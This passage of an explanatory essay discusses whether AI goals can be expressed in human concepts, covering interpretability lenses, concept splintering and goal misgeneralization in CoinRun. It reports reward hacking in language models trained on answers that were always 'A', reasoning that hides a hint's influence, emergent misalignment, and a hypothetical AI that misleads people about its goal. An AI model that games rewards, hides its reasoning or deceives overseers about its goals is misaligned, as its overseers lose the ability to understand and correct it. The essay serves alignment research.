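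This shows that people can name a quality without being able to define it, and then combine the name with ordinary words. But as with the probes for difficulty, the researchers already knew which quality they were looking for. A new word also isn't enough to make a goal expressible. "The AI wants more blick" is short, but it's meaningless to someone who hasn't learned what blick is. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it, and say that a useful new word has to be close enough to what people already know for them to learn it. They add that words stay in use only if they are neither too detailed nor too vague, which suggests that an oversized concept would make a poor word.

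They also reject the idea that larger models will come to share all our concepts automatically. They argue that the gap between human and machine concepts may have narrowed while machines were approaching human ability, but that superhuman machines will widen it because they will be able to do things we don't know how to do. That is plausible for chess and physics, but it doesn't follow that the gap will widen for concepts like "dog". Their argument also assumes that humans and machines differ even on concepts they seem to share, and their experiments don't test this.

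### What a language model can put into words

A language model might be able to tell people about its concepts, but only if it can put them into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) investigated which of its internal representations a model can report, working mostly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activations h would change the network's final layer, at that point in the text and at later points. Averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J, which indicates what the activations tend to make the model say in general and not just in one context. Multiplying h by J and passing the result through the model's output weights W gives a score for every word in its vocabulary:

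scores = W × norm(J × h)

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling of activations. The highest-scoring words are those that the model is most disposed to say, immediately or later. When the researchers gave the model a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider", although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

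These reportable representations account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations. To test how much they matter, the researchers split the model's activity for a concept into a reportable part, typically 6–7% of its variance, and the rest. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then tried to replace its choice with another. Swapping the reportable part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

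A language model can use information without relying on the part of its processing that it can report on. In an experiment in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a model read a passage in Spanish while researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the reportable part. The model named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. The paper compares such processing to the way the brain adjusts posture and controls breathing without our noticing.

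A model can use ordinary concepts without putting them into words, so it doesn't follow that 90% of the model's activity involves alien concepts. In another test, the model tracked line length, an ordinary concept, to decide where to break lines. It wasn't putting the length into words at the time, and changing the reportable number didn't affect where the breaks came. When the researchers asked about line length directly, the number appeared in the lens.

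The lens is also poorly suited to finding concepts that have no name. It scores only single entries in the model's vocabulary, although the researchers describe extensions to longer phrases, and some entry always ranks highest, even when none fits. If the model had a concept like the one behind AlphaZero's queen retreat, the lens might show "move" and "regroup", and a researcher might mistake those words for the whole concept.

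The results are somewhat encouraging for goals, because pursuing a goal through a long and changing plan takes flexible reasoning, which is where the reportable representations seem to matter most. In two models that misbehaved because of other training, the lens showed words such as "reward", "bias", "secretly" and "trick". But the researchers already knew what was wrong with those models, and both faults have ordinary names. A goal that worked more like a habit might affect the model's behaviour without passing through the reportable representations.

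### Stating a goal about an advanced concept

If an AI's goal is about a concept people can learn, they can express the goal once they learn the concept. In the earlier example of two towns on a polluted river, an AI inferred a cause of illness that nobody had thought of. Once people learned about the pollution, their concepts would mediate between the two towns' records, as the theorem about natural latents requires, and "keep the river clean" would state the goal. The statement only has to be brief for someone who already knows the concept, just as physicists can state in one line a theory that takes a student years to understand.

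People have to be taught the concepts before they need to know the AI's goal, though, and a fast-learning AI might keep learning new concepts faster than people could. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* adds that if people have to rely on the AI's own explanations, it can easily mislead them. AlphaZero had no reason to deceive the grandmasters, and they could check whether its plans worked. An AI that wanted to hide its goal could teach people a simpler concept that matched its behaviour so far.

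People might be able to state a goal about an oversized concept only by leaving out most of the concept. Suppose an AI wants to maximise a weighted sum of 1,000 independent traits of the world with equal variance, where the kth most important trait has a weight of 1/k. A description of the ten most important traits would account for 94% of the variance in how much the AI likes ordinary situations, so it would look like an excellent summary. But if the AI became able to raise every trait by the same amount, those ten would provide only 39% of its gain, and the 990 omitted traits would provide the other 61%. If the weights were equal, ten traits would account for just 1% of the variance, and people would at least notice that their description was bad.

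## Features that come apart outside the training conditions

A description that leaves out part of a goal can stay accurate as long as the missing part accompanies the rest. The same is true of definitions. Before the twentieth century, doctors could define death as the heart stopping, because people whose hearts stopped also stopped responding, and their brains soon began to decay. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and start it again. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical police AI that still uses the old definition and arrests heart transplant surgeons for causing their patients' deaths.

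Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI and one of the paper's authors, calls this splintering. A concept splinters when features that always occurred together stop doing so, and it becomes unclear which of them the concept refers to. Franklin and colleagues think any concept outside mathematics can splinter, because they regard all such concepts as collections of correlated features. If an AI's goal splintered after training, people who had described the goal correctly until then might no longer know what the AI was pursuing.

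### A coarse model and a finer one

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong outlined a formal account in which a model consists of a set of features, the situations where the model is valid, and probabilities for predicting some features from others. In the ideal gas law, for example, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas. The law treats a litre of oxygen and a litre of nitrogen at the same temperature and pressure as the same situation. The more accurate van der Waals equation distinguishes them because their molecules differ in size.

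Let q be the map that takes each situation e* in the finer model to the situation it looks like in the coarser one. If a goal gives each coarse situation e the value R(e), its finer version R* should agree wherever the old model applied:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

Many different functions R* satisfy this equation. The goal splinters if several reasonably simple ones disagree about a situation that the finer model allows.

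Armstrong borrows an example in which a factory sorts "rubes", which are red, smooth cubes that stay dark, from "bleggs", which are blue, furry eggs that glow. Suppose that an AI learns to value rubes and scores an object by adding up a weight for each feature it has:

R* = α × red + β × smooth + γ × cube + δ × dark

If the weights add up to 1, every rube scores 1 and every blegg scores 0. Weights of −1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5 therefore work as well in the factory as any others that add up to 1. But an AI with those weights would give a blue, smooth, dark cube a score of 2, so it would have reason to paint its rubes blue. That is a strange goal for an AI that learned to value rubes, but people could state it exactly with four numbers.

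Features that occurred together in training can separate because the world changes or because the AI's model of it does. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs may learn to sort by colour, in which case it will mislabel a white cat even though its model hasn't changed. An AI might also stay in familiar surroundings and discover that something it had treated as one thing is really two. Armstrong places both kinds of change on one continuum, from a car painted a new colour to a new theory of physics. A commenter on his work wanted to treat them separately because they need different precautions. Developers can watch for unfamiliar conditions, but to control how an AI revises its concepts they have to change how it learns.

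### An agent that ran past the coin

The best-known case of splintering in a trained system comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million steps. Only the coin earned a reward, and it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues something other than what training rewarded.

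The goals "get the coin", "reach the wall" and "go right" all fit the training levels equally well. To tell the last two apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there, so it was going right rather than seeking the wall. The system also had a critic, a part that estimated future reward and guided the training of the part that chose the moves. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions beside the wall, and the coin's presence made no noticeable difference. So one training process produced a different proxy for the coin in each part of the system.

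A later paper on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), reported that an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A program that just moved right, with random jumps, ran into the coin in 55.50% of them. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent's goal was easy to name, but Langosco and colleagues had made the features coincide in training, so they knew which ones might separate. Franklin and colleagues mention a medical case that is more informative because nobody arranged the coincidence, and people could still name the proxy once they found it. A classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays turned out to be detecting chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition.

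Two of Langosco and colleagues' other experiments show how a short description of an agent's goal can be slightly wrong. In one game, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. "Collect keys" only roughly describes its goal, because the agent didn't reliably distinguish a key in the maze from a picture of one it owned.

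In the other experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had rewarded colour and shape equally, so the preference for colour must have come from the network's design or the way it learns.

### The same mistake in language models

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a case like CoinRun in language models. The models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A, so "choose the correct answer" and "choose A" earned the same reward. They learned to choose answers by position, a rule as easy to state as "go right" in CoinRun, and their behaviour also changed on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data.

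A model that writes out its reasoning might reveal a goal like this, but not reliably. The same paper cites a 2023 experiment in which the answer to every worked example in a prompt was A. The models made up justifications for answering A without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%. The paper also cites a 2026 study in which Young gave misleading hints to models that reason before they answer. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, so someone who read only the answer would have missed the hint's influence. The reverse happened in only 0.5% of cases.

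*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) treats emergent misalignment as a related failure. Researchers have produced it by training models on insecure code, bad advice, examples of cheating to get a high score, and even unpopular aesthetic preferences. The last result is surprising because most people wouldn't expect unusual taste to go together with bad behaviour. Someone who read the training data might therefore fail to predict which features a model would keep together in new situations. Even so, the resulting bad behaviour is mostly of a familiar kind.

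### Thirty combinations that training leaves open

Each of these experiments separated only a few features. The number of ways a goal can go wrong grows very quickly as more features coincide. Suppose an AI learns its goal from examples of people doing well and people doing badly. Everyone in the first group smiles, is healthy, has friends, lives at home and remembers yesterday, and none of these is true of anyone in the second group.

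Five on-off features allow 2^5 = 32 combinations, but the training examples cover only two of them. A person with all five features is doing well, and a person with none is doing badly. The AI has never encountered the other 30, so how it values them is an accident of its design and training.

If the AI rates each combination as either good or bad, then 2^30 goals, or about 1.07 billion, fit the examples perfectly. With one of these goals, the AI might favour smiling, healthy people who have no friends and remember nothing, but reject the same people if they live at home. All the features have everyday names, but nobody could sum up the pattern. Most of the billion goals are just as hard to sum up. There are only about a million strings of fewer than 20 yes-or-no symbols, so in any given code, fewer than one in a thousand of these goals can have a description that short.

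People could still write down all 32 values for five features, but 20 features would require a list of 1,048,576 values, and training would again fix only two of them. An arbitrary goal over 20 features would therefore be alien, even though each feature is familiar.

However, networks tend to learn simple rules, which makes most of these goals unlikely. If the AI adds up a weight for each of the five features and compares the total with a threshold, fewer than 100,000 of the billion goals remain possible. If it only checks whether someone has all the features in some group, or at least one of them, 57 remain. Examples are "people who smile" and "people who are healthy and have friends". Each of the 57 can be stated in one sentence, and ten tests are enough to identify the AI's goal, five using people with only one of the features and five using people who lack only one.

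A feature that is simple for a network may not be simple for people. Image networks readily use non-robust features, which people can't see. Langosco and colleagues expect the proxies that agents pick up to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they rely on features the network favours or because they provide rewards more often.

A natural concept that explains why the five features occur together would help more than a general preference for simple rules. Suppose the AI has such a concept, well-being, and its goal attaches to it. The AI would then treat a smile only as evidence of well-being, and would value each of the 30 combinations according to how strongly it indicates that a person is well. According to the sparsity argument, this outcome is likely because feedback will usually select a concept from a short list of natural ones. But if the signs of well-being never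 conflicted in the AI's experience, it had no opportunity to learn which to trust when they do. It might still treat a permanent, chemically induced smile as excellent evidence of well-being.

Language models have an advantage here, because features that coincide in their feedback rarely coincide throughout their training text. For example, many novels have healthy characters without friends. Armstrong found such additional data useful when working with images that showed the same handwritten digit twice, one above the other. People see two features in such an image, the upper digit and the lower digit. A classifier could instead use hundreds, such as the upper left curve of the top zero. But if it is also given unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it can learn that the two digits vary separately while the parts of each digit stay together. The upper digit and the lower digit are then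 the two sensible candidates for what the labels meant.

### Concepts in pieces

A natural concept can't bind the features together if the network has only disconnected fragments of that concept. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce such fragments. Their main evidence is a comparison of two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs the point's colour, so the picture shows its output for every input.

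Kumar and colleagues compared two networks whose pictures of a skull look identical. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time. The other had the same layout but started with random weights, and the researchers trained it by gradient descent to copy the first network's picture. In the bred network, the skull's left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing a single weight can open the mouth wider or make the skull wink. In the trained network, nothing is symmetrical until the final layer, and changing any one weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast in two networks that draw a butterfly.

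Kumar and colleagues found what they call a fractured entangled representation in the trained network. It is fractured because one concept is represented in several separate pieces, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another. An AI with a fractured concept of a person might recognise people in offices one way and people in hospitals another way. The two ways would agree in the situations covered by training, but might disagree about people elsewhere. If the AI's goal depended on both, people could describe the pieces and still find no single concept that the goal was about.

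Language models show some signs of this. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but when asked to add three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten instead of nine every time. GPT-4 gets both right. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned a single procedure for adding, but it may also just have enough separate pieces to cover more cases. In 2025, an OpenAI image generator could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Researchers found that a network trained on the board game Othello tracked the board with a large collection of narrow rules, many of which applied only to particular squares.

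The skull is weaker evidence about goals than it might appear. The two networks give the same output for every point in the picture, so a goal that depended only on that output would be the same in both. The difference in structure would affect a goal only if the network kept learning or met inputs unlike those in training. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adds that two representations can match on everything a system observes and still differ on what would happen if something intervened. This matters because an AI has to intervene in the world to achieve a goal.

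People's choices may also explain much of the bred network's tidy structure. Visitors to Picbreeder tended to choose regular, symmetrical pictures early on, and the skull inherited its symmetry from one of those pictures. So the comparison doesn't show that a learner without human help would organise a skull the way people do.

Later papers suggest that fracture isn't inevitable but can have consequences. According to *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), gradient descent finds well-organised solutions, but only in a narrow range of network depths and patterns of connection. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compared networks that alternated between tasks and concluded that well-organised ones forget less. It predicted an exception for changes that don't fit a network's structure, such as a skull deliberately altered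 to conflict with it. If the same is true of large models, a fractured goal would be more likely to change as an AI kept learning. But these picture-drawing networks are tiny, and Kumar and colleagues accept that more data or a different design might unify a large model's concepts.

### When the AI's own model changes

An AI that keeps learning may replace the model of the world in which its goal was defined. If the new model doesn't contain the things the goal was about, the goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), and argued that the AI must resolve it before it can plan how to achieve its goal. A person who lives to please a god faces a similar problem if they lose their faith.

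A commenter on Wentworth's disagreement with Yudkowsky gave an extreme example, an imagined AI that models the world entirely as quantum fields and is trained to match a philosopher's judgements. It matches them perfectly, but nothing in its model represents the philosopher as a distinct thing. It might be predicting the sound waves in one part of his office, or the contents of the computer memory that holds his writings. During training, these proxies work as well as the philosopher himself. After he leaves the office, the sound waves there no longer carry his judgements, but the AI's criterion still gives them a score, and the AI can still try to maximise that score.

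People understand the phrase "the sound waves in that part of the office", but they might be unable to describe the rule the AI uses to score those waves when nobody is speaking. Training shaped this rule to extract judgements from speech, and its scores for other sounds are accidental, like the values of the 30 combinations. A goal of maximising this score would probably be alien.

Another commenter replied that developers routinely test models on data held out of training, so they would notice a proxy that failed. But such data usually come from the same source as the training data, with the philosopher still in his office, and no test can include his actual judgement of a situation he never considered. The same commenter expected a model trained on a great deal of English to translate its own concepts into English well. This reply is stronger, although a good translation doesn't ensure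 that the model's goal is about anything the translation covers. The example is also far from any practical system. Nobody could compute a whole office as quantum fields, and a learner that has to summarise would have a reason to represent the philosopher.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives a more general reply for learners that do summarise, because natural latents must carry over to any new model that explains the same observations. If "human" is a natural latent, a model that describes the world as quantum fields still determines where the humans are, just as a model that describes a gas as molecules determines its temperature. An AI with a goal about humans could therefore keep that goal when its model of physics changed.

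The reply covers changes to the AI's model but not changes to the world, because the theorem assumes that the old and new models assign the same probabilities to the same observations. In the example of death, suppose one part of the data is whether a person's heart has stopped, and the other is whether the person ever wakes again. As long as nobody wakes after their heart stops, either part reveals whether someone has died. If medicine improves until 30 of every 100 people whose hearts stop wake up later, knowing that a person's heart has stopped leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether they will wake, out of a maximum of 1 bit. The two parts no longer reveal the same thing, so the old concept of death is no longer a natural latent over them.

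A capable AI will often change its model and its surroundings together. Armstrong says that an AI becomes more capable when its model of the world improves, which gives it new ways to affect that world. An AI that learned how hearts work could restart them, and would then face cases that its old concept of death didn't cover. The theorem's guarantee covers the AI's concepts while it is learning, but not once it uses what it has learned to create new conditions.

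A concept that survives may also split into two or more. Armstrong gives the example of temperature. Physicists now define it by how a system's energy changes with its entropy, while how hot a day feels depends on a person's nerves and brain. Both ideas come from the everyday concept, and an AI that wanted warm weather might have to choose between them. Moral concepts split more often than physical ones. "Honour" once seemed to be a single thing, but it now covers reputation, integrity, chastity and revenge. If people described an AI's goal with a word like this, the word might split into several meanings while the AI's own concept stayed whole.

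### Carrying a goal across the break

Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for the task of extending a concept to new conditions. He thinks an AI should notice when its goal has splintered and produce several candidates for what it could now mean, instead of settling on one without telling anyone. He and his colleagues built a benchmark for this. In the training images, smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces have the word "sad". The system then encounters images in which the face and the word disagree. It should produce one candidate that follows the face and another that follows the word, and people then have to decide which one they meant.

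An AI could also be cautious until it has an answer, doing only what is acceptable under every candidate goal. This would work well with two candidates. With the billion arbitrary goals in the earlier example, it would paralyse the AI, because each of the 30 new combinations is acceptable under only half of the goals. Concept extrapolation therefore depends on having a reason to consider only a few candidates, such as a preference for simple rules or data that show which features vary separately.

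Armstrong believes the list of plausible candidates is often short. He imagines an AI that learns from videos of happy people. The goal that best fits its training is to make more such videos, which isn't what anyone wants. He expects the goal of making actual people happy to come next, because an AI with a good model of the world could easily work out that the videos show real people. It would need a much more complicated theory to connect the videos with share prices or the moons of Jupiter. Both leading candidates are also easy to state. If he is right, developers could rule out the videos and be left with roughly what they wanted. But Armstrong told AXRP that he hadn't proved this. He can construct toy examples where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails, and he thinks only experiments can establish which kind is typical.

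The successful game experiments mostly avoid the problem by separating the features during training. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents learned to find coins anywhere if the training coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of the level. Agents in the cheese maze, by contrast, kept using location as a guide until the cheese appeared across quite a large region during training.

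Developers may not know which features to separate, so *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used an algorithm to choose the training levels. The algorithm looks for levels where the agent has high regret, meaning it gets much less reward than the best possible. An agent that runs past coins has low regret when the coin is at the end of the level and high regret when the coin is somewhere else. The algorithm therefore tends to select levels where the proxy and the real goal conflict, which reduced misgeneralization.

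This approach can find a harmful coincidence that nobody has noticed, but only if some of the available levels lack it. It also works best when the goal is simple. For 20 features that always coincide, 40 well-chosen tests can identify any goal that requires either all the features in some group or at least one of them. Identifying an arbitrary goal over the same 20 features would take more than a million tests.
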